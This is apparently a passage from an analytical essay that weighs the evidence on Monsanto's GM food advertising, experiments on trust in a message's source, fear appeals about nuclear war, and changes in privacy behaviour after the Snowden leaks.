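Monsanto's advertisements were full pages, mostly of text, in newspapers and magazines with well-off readers. *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999) quotes the best known: "Food biotechnology is a matter of opinions. Monsanto believes you should hear them all." The advertisements gave contact details for Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which opposed the company. Another advertisement, quoted in *Un caso di greenwashing ormai classico* (Bruno, 2022), said that worrying about hunger in future generations would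 not feed them, but food biotechnology would.

In principle, this approach was better than Nevada's because it admitted that there was another side. Opponents thought the openness was fake. In *Counter-spun*, Monbiot (1998) objected that the debate was pointless because Monsanto would carry on whatever people said.

Some of the claims were also untrue. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Annual Report 1999* records that the campaign drew 81 complaints and that the regulator found some claims misleading. Monsanto (1999) apologised and listed the four complaints upheld. Two were about advertisements implying that more than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes, when that number applied to its GM products taken together. The third was about a claim that the company had tested the safety of its crops for 20 years, when it could document only 16. The fourth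 was about quoting academics who saw GM as an extension of ordinary plant breeding without making clear that experts disagreed. The regulator rejected most of the other complaints and accepted that Monsanto had enough evidence for its opinions on environmental benefits.

The best-known evidence of failure is a Greenberg Research survey for Monsanto that was leaked to Greenpeace. BioWorld reported that the share of the British public who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, though Farmers Weekly's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the first figure as 35%. Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999) reported that in March 1999 Monsanto's president, Hendrik Verfaillie, admitted that the campaign had backfired and that activists had outsmarted the company. His admission adds little evidence, because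 he presumably based it on the same polls as everyone else.

The 13-point rise is measured from eight months before the first advertisement appeared. Greenberg also asked people how they felt about the term "genetic modification", and that question has a figure from just before the campaign. The share with negative feelings rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998 and 50% in September. At the pace before May, just over a point a month, it would have reached about 48.6% by September without any advertising. That leaves 1.4 points for the advertising and anything else new that summer. The same calculation for people who found GM food unacceptable leaves 3 to 4 points, if the 44% that Arthur gives for the period before the campaign is treated as a May figure. With polls of 1,000 people each, chance alone could shift either estimate by about 6 points.

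A lot else happened that summer. In June Prince Charles attacked GM food in the *Daily Telegraph*, in July protesters pulled up GM crops, and in August the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Labels saying that food might contain GM ingredients became compulsory that year, so more shoppers would have noticed them. Britain had also been through the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. Officials had told people for years that beef was safe, and in 1996 had to admit that the disease had probably killed some who ate it. Greenberg blamed BSE for much of the distrust. In focus groups for the Greenberg report, telling people that British food safety agencies had approved a seed made them like it less, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*.

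Advertising and news can't be fully separated here. According to Monbiot, Prince Charles's article took up Monsanto's call for a debate, so the campaign may have helped provoke the news coverage that drowned it out.

In the leaked survey, Greenberg also found growing support for GM food among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", a result that accounts of the failure tend to omit. Monsanto had aimed its advertisements at the "upper socio-economic segment" of the public, so the campaign may have worked on its intended audience while opinion in the rest of the country worsened for other reasons. Monsanto's lobbyists, who were meeting some of these people in person, may instead have persuaded them. Nobody kept a comparable group of readers away from the advertisements, so it is impossible to know which explanation is right.

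### Campaigns with other speakers

The American biotechnology industry concluded that it should advertise more, and sooner. In 2000 Monsanto and six other companies, as the Council for Biotechnology Information, began a television and press campaign to stop the European reaction from spreading to the United States. Beddall, writing in The Grocer, put the budget at $50 million for the first year, with at least two more years to follow. The advertisements had soft-focus pictures and promised bigger harvests, fewer pesticides and healthier food.

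Little is known about what this money achieved. Americans had been less worried about GM food than the British to begin with, had not been through the BSE crisis, generally trusted their food regulators, and had no labels showing which foods were GM. If American opinion stayed calmer than British opinion, it might have done so without the advertisements. A rise in concern would not have been good evidence that the advertisements had failed either, because the campaign coincided with a food scare. In September 2000 a company recalled taco shells containing a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals.

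A Swiss campaign may be better evidence that the speaker matters, although its message was different too. In June 1998, the month when Monsanto's advertisements began in Britain, Swiss voters rejected a ban on genetic engineering by two to one. Holder, who regretted the result, gives much of the credit to the choice of speakers. Biotechnology companies stayed in the background while farmers' unions, patients' groups and Nobel prizewinners made the case, and young scientists argued with people in the street. But these speakers talked mainly about medical research and jobs. Voters may have been protecting new medicines, as the people in Britain's GM Nation? groups might have done, whoever was asking.

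### The same leaflet under three names

*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reports an experiment that separated the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message. *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (Scholderer, 2004) describes the experiment in more detail. In June and July 1999, interviewers in shopping malls in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain recruited 1,405 people who regularly drank beer or ate yoghurt. They first asked each person three questions about their views on GM food, and turned away anyone who gave the most hostile answer to all three.

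Each participant then looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one of them labelled as genetically modified. The GM beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, while the GM yoghurt was fat-free but smooth, and had no additives. A control group of about 200 people received nothing else. The others also received either a four-page brochure with the arguments for and against GM food or a single page about the GM product and its advantages. The researchers randomly attributed the text to an industry association, a consumer association or the European Commission. They had invented both associations. Participants ranked the products, rated the risks and benefits of GM food, and said how much they trusted the source.

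Neither text had much effect on attitudes, and it made very little difference whether a consumer association or an industry association was named as the source.

The texts did seem to affect which product people preferred. Scholderer and Frewer analysed these choices separately, adding some Danish and German participants who saw conventional advertisements. If people had picked at random, 25% would have put the GM product first.

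| What people received | Put the GM product first |
|---|---|
| Labelled products only | 20.3% |
| Balanced brochure | 14.0% |
| Page about the product | 14.0% |
| Advertisement appealing to social values | 15.0% |
| Advertisement appealing to a taste for new things | 13.3% |

Every kind of information made the GM product less popular, including the advertisements for it. Scholderer argues that the texts reminded people of an opinion they already held, and that they then chose accordingly. He cites a German experiment that fits this explanation, in which Hans Peter Peters showed 400 people newspaper articles and television features about gene technology and recorded their thoughts. The more positive the message was, the more objections people raised.

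If that is right, Monsanto's advertisements could have put some shoppers off GM food without changing anyone's opinion of it. The evidence for the drop is not very strong, though. With a control group of about 200, the drop amounts to roughly a dozen people's choices, and nobody had to pay for or taste anything.

### Whether trust causes attitudes or follows from them

Participants who had liked GM food beforehand trusted the source more afterwards, whichever name was on the text. Frewer and her co-authors concluded that people judged the speaker by whether the speaker agreed with them, and that trust was not driving their view of the risk.

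This seriously challenges the trust view, but the effects are small. Scholderer reports that earlier attitudes accounted for 7% of the differences in how expert people thought the source was and 10% of the differences in how trustworthy they thought it was. The name on the text accounted for 4% and 6% respectively. His figures for the separate countries are mostly lower than these averages, and in Italy the name mattered about as much as earlier attitudes. He nevertheless warns that a consumer organisation that spoke up for GM food might lose its credibility altogether. The experiment doesn't support so strong a warning, because the researchers measured trust only once, at the end, and so couldn't observe anyone losing it.

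A bigger problem with measuring trust only at the end is that the analysis could mistake an effect of distrust for its cause. Someone who had distrusted the food industry since the BSE crisis might have turned against GM food for that reason years earlier. That person would arrive at the mall with a poor opinion of GM food and later report distrusting the industry association, and the analysis would count the opinion of GM food as the cause of the distrust. The experiment randomly assigned which name people saw, so it is good evidence about the effect of a name but much weaker evidence about where people's attitudes came from.

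The names may also have seemed too similar to participants. Invented associations have no reputation, and only a small share of trust depended on the name. *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, a working paper from the same project by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues, reports that Germans trusted industry as much as the other sources. A doctor or a relative might have had more influence than an unknown consumer group. The Czech message about doctors and vaccines did change behaviour, although that experiment didn't test the same message from anyone else.

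The working paper also contains some evidence for the trust view. People who read the page about the GM product were more likely to choose it if they thought the source was honest. But people who read the balanced brochure were more likely to choose the product if they thought the source was dishonest, which no simple version of the trust view predicts. People also rated the source's honesty after making their choice, so some may have given ratings that justified it.

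The experiment most undermines the idea, held in some form by many planners, that a company can fix its problem by finding a better spokesperson. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) note that experts had been recommending accurate information from trusted sources, on the assumption that the benefits of GM food were obvious, but they weren't obvious to shoppers. The experts whom Scholderer interviewed conceded that the GM foods then on sale offered consumers little beyond a possibly lower price, which a different spokesperson would not have changed.

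The results did not support the explanation view either, since the brochure failed whichever source was named on it. Reading a brochure for a few minutes in a shopping mall is a much weaker test of explanation than the five-week course that made American students more favourable to GM food, but it is a fair test of what an advertising campaign can be expected to achieve.

Slovic and Wynne think trust depends on an institution's conduct over many years, and they never claimed that a new name on a leaflet would be enough. A task force set up by the US energy secretary in 1991 reached a similar conclusion about Yucca Mountain. After two years of public meetings, its members decided that distrust of the department was "not irrational" and would last a long time. To overcome it, the department would have to take steps that a trusted organisation would not need. One such step, which Slovic's students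 had rated highly, would be to give local people the legal power to shut a plant down. Neither the nuclear industry in Nevada nor Monsanto in Britain offered the public anything like that.

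## Do frightening messages lead people to act? Warnings about nuclear war

Campaigners against nuclear war have wanted people to worry more, whereas the companies that advertised nuclear waste sites and GM food wanted to reassure them. Since 1945 the campaigners have described burning cities in magazines, on the radio and on television. Civil defence officials described the same danger, usually to get people to prepare for it at home. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, mostly about illness, and the results give some idea of what the nuclear campaigners could reasonably have expected.

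### What fear does in experiments

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the messages recommended. That would put the average person who received one at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. The researchers looked for circumstances in which frightening messages backfire and found none.

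The messages frightened people much more than they changed them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, a frightening message raised fear by one standard deviation. A speaker who sees that listeners are frightened can therefore easily overestimate how much they will do in response.

The average of 0.29 also mixes actions with opinions. In 2013 Peters, Ruiter and Kok pooled eight studies that measured behaviour, and the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message were no more likely to get a tetanus jab than people who saw one without it.

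Warnings about nuclear war may not offer people an action they believe will work. In one experiment on HIV, some people read that condoms prevent infection and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, the frightening warning about HIV strengthened intentions by 0.76 of a standard deviation in the first group and weakened them by 0.19 in the second, though each figure comes from only 30 people.

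*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) tested whether fear appeals have more effect on intentions and behaviour if they also say that the recommended action works, or that the reader can take it. It used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the action worked and 0.18 when they did not say whether it worked. Adding that the reader could take the action made no difference. Most of this evidence comes from comparing separate studies, which may differ in other ways. Messages that cast doubt on the action had an effect of 0.23, no worse than messages that did not say whether it worked. This is odd if belief in the action is what matters, although there were only 17 such comparisons.

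The effect also varied with the danger.

| Subject of the warning | Effect on intentions and behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.55 | 16 |
| Vaccines, other diseases and weight | 0.52 | 30 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.32 | 33 |
| Smoking | 0.27 | 29 |
| Driving | 0.13 | 6 |
| Dental hygiene | 0.10 | 11 |
| Environment and society | 0.06 | 11 |

The topic in the bottom row is the closest to nuclear war, and warnings about it had a tiny effect. One possible reason is that a person can book a cancer test but can't clean up a river or prevent a war alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because people have complete control over brushing their teeth, and warnings about that had little more effect.

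### One world or none

The atomic scientists who campaigned after Hiroshima were good at describing the danger. Their slogan, "One world or none", was also the title of their 1946 book. The office manager of the Chicago group advised a speaker: "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background" (Boyer, 1998, *Fallout*). A 1947 *Reader's Digest* article imagined a radioactive mist that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

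The scientists were much vaguer about what readers should do. They wanted international control of atomic energy, but some meant a United Nations agency and others a world government with its own armed force. In February 1946 William Higinbotham, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, asked the advertising industry's public-service body, the War Advertising Council, for help. Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* describes the radio campaign that followed. From late that summer, announcers read short messages on popular programmes, including Bob Hope's. The messages told listeners that atomic energy was their immediate problem, and that they should read the newspapers, form discussion groups and remember that their votes might someday matter. The scientists couldn't raise enough money for the pamphlet and print advertisements that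 might have explained more.

Researchers surveyed the American public in June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy's bomb tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reported the findings in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. About 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

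Most of the unworried half accepted that the bomb was dangerous. Only one in seven explained their calm by saying it posed no threat, for example because only America had it. The rest mostly gave reasons that would apply to any distant problem. They said they were busy, they couldn't do anything about it, or it was the government's job. An apple picker who earned a dollar a bushel saw no reason to worry. Another person Eberhart quotes knew the bomb could destroy cities but left the worrying to the government.

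The scientists had been repeating two facts, that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defence against it. Most people had accepted the first. About a quarter couldn't say how long other countries would need, but only 2% thought they would never manage it. Fewer people had accepted the second. A quarter agreed there was no defence, while well over a third expected America to invent one before any other country had the bomb.

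Even the fact that people did learn had little effect on the policies they wanted. The public overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Most opponents thought this meant handing a secret to foreigners, although most had just told the interviewer that foreigners would work it out fairly soon. A third of the public couldn't say what the United Nations was for.

These surveys can't show whether the radio messages worked, because the messages had barely started and the surveys had no comparison group. But the surveys came after nearly a year of lectures, broadcasts and magazine articles, so they show that a frightening message can reach almost everyone and leave most of them willing to let somebody else deal with the danger.

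The same scientists did better when they asked for something Congress could grant. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that they thought would put atomic research under military control. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes how they organised against it and had effectively defeated it by December. A bill they preferred, which set up a civilian commission, became law in August 1946. People who wrote to their senators about it were writing to someone who could vote on it. The scientists' fear campaign may have helped, but they were also lobbying in Washington in person.

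Melillo calls the advertising campaign a missed opportunity to make President Truman negotiate further with the Soviet Union. Clearer instructions might well have produced more letters to the White House. But Truman's government had already proposed a plan for international control, and the talks at the United Nations ended in deadlock. American listeners had no obvious way to influence the Soviet position. Drueding adds that from 1946 onwards, accusations of communism weakened the scientists' movement from outside and within.

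### Whether fear fed the arms race

Boyer thinks the campaign backfired because the scientists taught Americans to dread the bomb without convincing them that diplomacy could protect them. Many, he argues, concluded that they would be safest with more bombs than anyone else. When Truman approved work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, came to a similar conclusion in 1951, writing that scientists had left the public "half-educated" and had frightened many people into "abject fear or blind hatred".

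If this is right, support for keeping the bomb should have grown as the campaign spread. But few Americans wanted to give it up even at the start. In an October 1945 poll that Melillo cites, taken when the campaign had barely begun, only 17% wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. Eberhart's respondents mostly explained their opposition by mentioning the secret, and their distrust of Russia was already widespread. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, which would probably have increased support for a bigger American one whatever scientists had written in *Collier's*. Boyer himself says the scientists had lost most of their influence by then.

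Boyer gives no evidence that the most frightened people were also the keenest on building more bombs, though such evidence would be useful. He first published the argument in 1986 to criticise the scare tactics of that decade's antinuclear campaigners, whose cause he supported.

Part of his case still holds up. Eberhart found many people who reasoned that nobody would dare to start a war if it meant facing such a terrible weapon. A more vivid description of the bomb would only have strengthened their case for keeping it. Frightened people will look for safety, but a campaigner can't count on them to agree on what would make them safe. However, Boyer thinks alarm about radioactive fallout played a crucial part in the pressure for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That fear came with a specific remedy that governments could adopt.

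### Turtles, shelters and whitewash

Civil defence officials told people how to protect themselves. The American government's school film *Duck and Cover*, first shown in early 1952, starred a cartoon turtle called Bert, who pulled his head into his shell at the first sign of danger. The film taught children to drop to the floor and cover their heads and necks. This was reasonable advice for children far enough from an explosion to be at risk mainly from flying glass, but useless for those close to it.

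The campaign changed behaviour, since millions of children practised crouching under their desks. They did so because their teachers told them to, so the drills are evidence of what schools can require rather than of what fear can persuade people to do. The drills were memorable, though, and when Boyer asked audiences in the 1980s about their nuclear memories, people repeatedly mentioned sirens, shelters and school desks.

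The shelter drive of 1961 is a better test, because families had to decide for themselves. On 25 July, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy told Americans on television that people outside the area of blast and fire could still be saved if they had shelter. The government then printed about 25 million copies of a booklet on protection from fallout. The message was close to those that work in experiments, because it described a deadly and personal danger, recommended a specific action and said that the action would work. Families also had to build a shelter only once, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals are more effective for one-off actions than for repeated ones.

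Historians usually put the number of home shelters at about 200,000 by 1965. The United States then had about 57 million households, so roughly one in 290 had a shelter. The number had probably risen steeply, because a congressional survey in 1960 counted only 1,565 in 35 states. Both totals are rough, partly because some owners hid their shelters from the neighbours. The drive seems to have persuaded only a small minority to take on the expense and inconvenience of building one.

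Cost was one obstacle, although officials had estimated that a basic shelter of concrete blocks in a basement needed only $150 to $200 of materials. Many people in flats had nowhere to put one. Others, having seen pictures of Hiroshima, may have doubted official claims that a shelter would save them. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that about 40% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by 1983.

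In Britain, disbelief of this kind became a political problem. During the 1970s the government prepared a booklet, *Protect and Survive*, to give out only if war seemed close, but put it on sale in May 1980 after press reports about it. It told families to make an inner refuge by leaning doors against a wall and piling bags of earth on them, to whitewash their windows against the heat, and to store enough food and water for 14 days. Most of the advice was for a crisis that never came, so the number of refuges would be a poor measure of the booklet's success.

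The historian E. P. Thompson replied the same year with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. Campaigners used the government's booklet as proof that it was preparing for a war and had no serious way to protect anyone. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain's main antinuclear group, rose from about 4,000 in 1979 to 9,000 in 1980, 50,000 in 1982 and 100,000 in 1984.

The main cause of the British protest movement was probably NATO's decision in December 1979 to station new American nuclear missiles in Britain and other European countries. West Germany and the Netherlands, which were also due to receive missiles, had huge protests in the same years without *Protect and Survive*. The booklet gave British protesters an easy target and Thompson a good title. It may have brought in some members who would otherwise have stayed at home, and there is no sign that it calmed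 the public.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding countryside. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, though other estimates are as low as 80 million. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and conservatives warned of mass hysteria. Psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

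The film recommended no action. One antinuclear group hoped to advertise a free telephone number during the broadcast, but ABC refused to show the group's advertisement then or for the following 48 hours.

Researchers knew about the broadcast unusually far in advance, so they could question people before it aired. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after it. Fiske reports that viewers became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival after a nuclear war, and that less-educated viewers became more worried. Viewers' opinions on nuclear policy did not change.

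*Before and after the day after* (Adams, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random national telephone surveys carried out before and after the nuclear war film *The Day After* on the evening ABC broadcast it. The researchers also tracked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found no transformation in people's views of nuclear weapons and no new mass movement. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, whose policies many people had expected the film to discredit.

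Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that studies of this kind had missed something, so they asked about feelings and plans as well as policies. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more, felt less able to help prevent it, rated their chances of survival lower and were less keen to survive. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched it.

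None of these studies found that the film changed people's minds about weapons policy, and neither did the dozen or so others that Fiske lists. The studies disagree about whether the film affected people's sense of their own power. Fiske concluded in 1986 that it had not, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less powerful after watching it.

Differences in study design could explain some of this. Many of the effects that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who hadn't watched, presumably because of the publicity. A study that compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed those effects, because both groups changed. A survey that began on the evening of the broadcast would also have missed them, because most of the publicity had already happened.

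Schofield and Pavelchak left a longer gap between their two surveys, so other events could have affected the answers. Three days after the broadcast, for instance, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. Americans' expectation of nuclear war had also been falling since 1982, according to survey data cited in Powell's master's thesis, so any increase caused by the film would have gone against the existing trend.

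People's intentions led to very little visible action. Overpeck reports that ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Helplines that had prepared for panic received few calls. More than 500 people attended a candlelit vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film is set. Some viewers called an antinuclear number given on television or contacted campaign groups, but Fiske says they mainly wanted information. The extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

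Overpeck is more positive, arguing that the film got many Americans to take part in an important debate. That may be a reasonable defence of the broadcast, but most of the activity he describes came from groups that were already campaigning and had spent months preparing for it.

A 1972 study of an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had much the same results. The film made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences.

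Reagan was one of the few viewers who could do something about nuclear war himself. He wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed". According to Overpeck, he became convinced that nobody could win such a war, and he sped up research into a shield against missiles. He also went ahead with placing new American missiles in Europe, which the freeze campaigners, who had seen the same film, opposed.

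### A danger nobody can reduce alone

Most Americans in the early 1980s already held the beliefs that a frightening message tries to create. Fiske cites a survey in Pittsburgh in which the average person estimated a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in their lifetime. Most people expected to die if it happened, and 77% of Americans supported a freeze by both sides. Even so, she writes, "Most people do nothing". Most didn't write letters, sign petitions or give money. She points out that this is normal in politics, where few people do more than vote.

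The small minorities who acted differed from everyone else mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and what they believed could be done about it.

| | Can nuclear war be prevented? | Can it be survived? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Doubted that they could affect it | No | Nothing |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes, by citizens acting together | No | Wrote letters, gave money, joined groups |
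| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food |

Activists' opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than the average person's. Survivalists thought war was fairly likely but said they weren't worried about it. Both groups' actions matched the remedies they believed in.

This fits the experiments on fear appeals, but it doesn't prove that belief in a remedy causes action. People may come to believe that protest works because they have joined a group and made friends there. Activists also tended to feel in control of their lives generally and took part in other kinds of politics, and a campaign can't easily bring about either of these.

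It is especially hard to frighten people into acting against a danger like nuclear war, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a movement of one million people could cut the chance of nuclear war from 33% to 30%. Each member's average share of that reduction would be 3 in 100 million. Someone who joined only to save their own life would be giving up their evenings for a tiny reduction in risk, whereas someone who gets a tetanus jab removes nearly all of their own risk of tetanus. On this reasoning, the unworried people of 1946 who said they couldn't do anything about the bomb were more or less right.

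The result is very different for someone who cares about other people. If a nuclear war would kill nearly all of the roughly 230 million Americans alive in 1983, reducing the risk by 3 in 100 million would save about seven lives on average, which is a lot for a few evenings' work. So a person can have a strong reason to join a movement against nuclear war, or against AI that might cause human extinction, even though joining will hardly affect their own safety.

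Fear appeals usually stress personal danger, which gives people the weakest reason to join in collective action. In 1946 Higinbotham warned readers of the *New York Times Magazine* that "you, your house, or your business may disappear in the next second". This was a vivid way to get attention, but a reader who took it personally could do little except hope or dig a shelter. Psychologists have seldom tested messages that combine a warning about harm to everyone with a credible plan for acting together. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, where the person who takes the advice usually gets most of the benefit.

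## Does concern turn into action? Internet privacy and security

People who worry about being watched or robbed online can change a setting, switch to another search engine or install an encryption program the same evening, usually for free, whereas people who feared nuclear war in 1983 could do very little about it on their own. If worry alone leads people to protect themselves, it should do so with internet privacy and security.

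### What Americans did after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained people's data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The news coverage reached more people than most warning campaigns do, although nobody planned it as one. Researchers treat it as a natural experiment, an event they didn't arrange but can use to compare behaviour before and after a known date. There was no control group, because the news reached everybody at once.

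For *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, Rainie and Madden (2015) surveyed 475 American adults about 18 months after the first leaked documents appeared. They asked about behaviour only if respondents had heard of the surveillance programmes, so the answers in the last four rows of this table are converted to shares of all adults.

| | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Had heard of the programmes | 87% |
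| Were concerned about surveillance of Americans | 52% |
| Took at least one step to hide information from the government | 30% |
| Changed how they used email, phones, search engines or social media | 22% |
| Used a search engine that keeps no history | 9% |
| Took up email encryption | 2% |

Concerned people were more likely to say they had changed their behaviour, but most reported no change. Among those who were at least somewhat concerned, 41% said they had changed how they used some technology. The figure for everyone who had heard of the programmes was 25%, which implies that fewer than one in ten of the unconcerned said the same.

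Even these small figures probably overstate the effect. One respondent told Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, that they had chosen stronger passwords because of thefts from retailers, not government monitoring. About 2% of those who had heard of the programmes said they had used Tor, a free network that hides which websites a person visits. That would be about 4 million Americans, but the estimate rests on about eight respondents, some of whom may have tried Tor only once.

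The most popular steps also wouldn't have stopped the NSA. A quarter of those who had heard of the programmes were using more complex passwords, and about a fifth had changed their privacy settings on social media. These steps keep out thieves and nosy acquaintances, but they don't prevent a company from handing over data it already holds.

Sören Preibusch avoided the problem of self-reports by using records of what people did online, many of them from Microsoft. His *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) compared the three weeks before the first story with the 30 weeks after it. In the week after that story, at most 3 more in every 100,000 users of Microsoft's search engine searched for "privacy". The birth of Prince George that July brought an extra 410 searchers per 100,000 over a week. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% and then fell below their old level. People read about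 Snowden himself for much longer than about privacy.

Few people took up new tools either. The number of Americans using Tor rose only from the third to the fifth week, by at most 10%, or 15,000 people. Slightly more people opened the privacy settings in Microsoft's browser, though the records don't show whether they changed any. Public interest faded while news coverage kept growing. By the thirtieth week, new web pages mentioning Snowden were appearing at 18 times the rate of the first day.

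Searches for "privacy" did jump later in the year, by 30 and then 50 per 100,000, in weeks when the news was about Facebook removing a privacy setting and Google removing privacy features from Gmail and Android. Preibusch can show only that the timing matched, but people plausibly took more notice of a change to something they used every day than of a secret programme.

### Searches that people stopped making

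Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined whether people had started to avoid certain searches. They followed 282 Google search terms in 11 countries throughout 2013. Some terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, some were personally embarrassing, and some were popular. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble. After the first story, searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% compared with the others. The same test for June 2012 found no such fall.

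Tucker had expected to find no effect, while Marthews, who ran a campaign group against surveillance, thought there might be one. Their first estimate of the effect in the United States was only about 5%, according to *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, noted that searches in other categories had fallen similarly, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government. Many of the "sensitive" terms were also rather tame. The government's list included "agriculture", and its terms were rated only 1.62 out of 5 on average for trouble with the government.

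A bigger worry is the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which must have led many people to look up explosives and terrorism. Searches on those subjects would have fallen by the summer even without Snowden's leaks. Marthews and Tucker partly address this by comparing just the five weeks before the first story with the five weeks after it, which leaves out the days when interest in the bombing was probably highest. In this narrower comparison, the fall in American searches was nearly as large, though less certain.

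Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found a much bigger change on Wikipedia. He tracked views of 48 articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014, and fitted one trend line to the months before the story and another to the months after. Views dropped by more than 30% between the end of the first line and the start of the second. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises his care but points out that he had data only for desktop computers, which people were gradually giving up for phones. That gradual shift can't explain a sudden drop, but the Boston bombing might explain part of it, because extra readers in April would have raised the end of the first line.

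Marthews and Tucker later argued, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), that the debate could move from whether surveillance has a chilling effect to what to do about it. Some people probably avoided some searches, but estimates range from 5% to over 30%, and it isn't clear how long the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports Penney's remark that the fall in Google searches was over within a few months.

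These results don't contradict Preibusch's. A tool like Tor takes time to find and slows browsing, while deciding not to look up "anthrax" takes a second and no new skills. A fall in a few hundred uncommon searches would also be too small to show in his totals. In the Pew survey, 11% of those who had heard of the programmes said they had avoided certain search terms, compared with 2% who had taken up email encryption. The easiest way to protect oneself was therefore to stop looking things up, one of the harms privacy campaigners had warned about.

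Marthews and Tucker mention that Tor's daily users quintupled worldwide in the summer and autumn of 2013, to more than 5 million. Preibusch attributes the September surge to criminals misusing the network, so the increase may not have been a mass response to Snowden.

### Whether simpler notices help

A privacy notice should be more likely than the Snowden stories to affect what people do, because it is about a particular company rather than a general danger, and people see it when they are deciding whether to give that company their data. When notices don't change behaviour, regulators have mostly blamed bad writing.

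Omri Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that privacy notices are useless when he and his colleague Adam Chilton tested that claim in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They circulated the paper to other scholars before collecting the data, to make their conclusions more credible. A market research firm then ran an online survey for them about risky sexual behaviour, which most people would want to keep private. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, participants saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from one with clear titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable typeface to one with none of these. A control group saw a blank screen instead.

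The policy was alarming because it stated that the researchers would sell people's answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. Yet simplifying it had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what they thought their rights were. People were happy with the policy, but so were those in the control group with the blank screen they saw instead.

In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) concluded that simplified notices about data "will have no effect" on consumers or companies. That conclusion goes well beyond what the experiment showed. People who fill in surveys for a market research firm are used to clicking through preliminaries, and they may have assumed that a respectable firm wouldn't really sell their sexual history. The experiment also doesn't distinguish people who didn't read the notice from people who read it and didn't mind.

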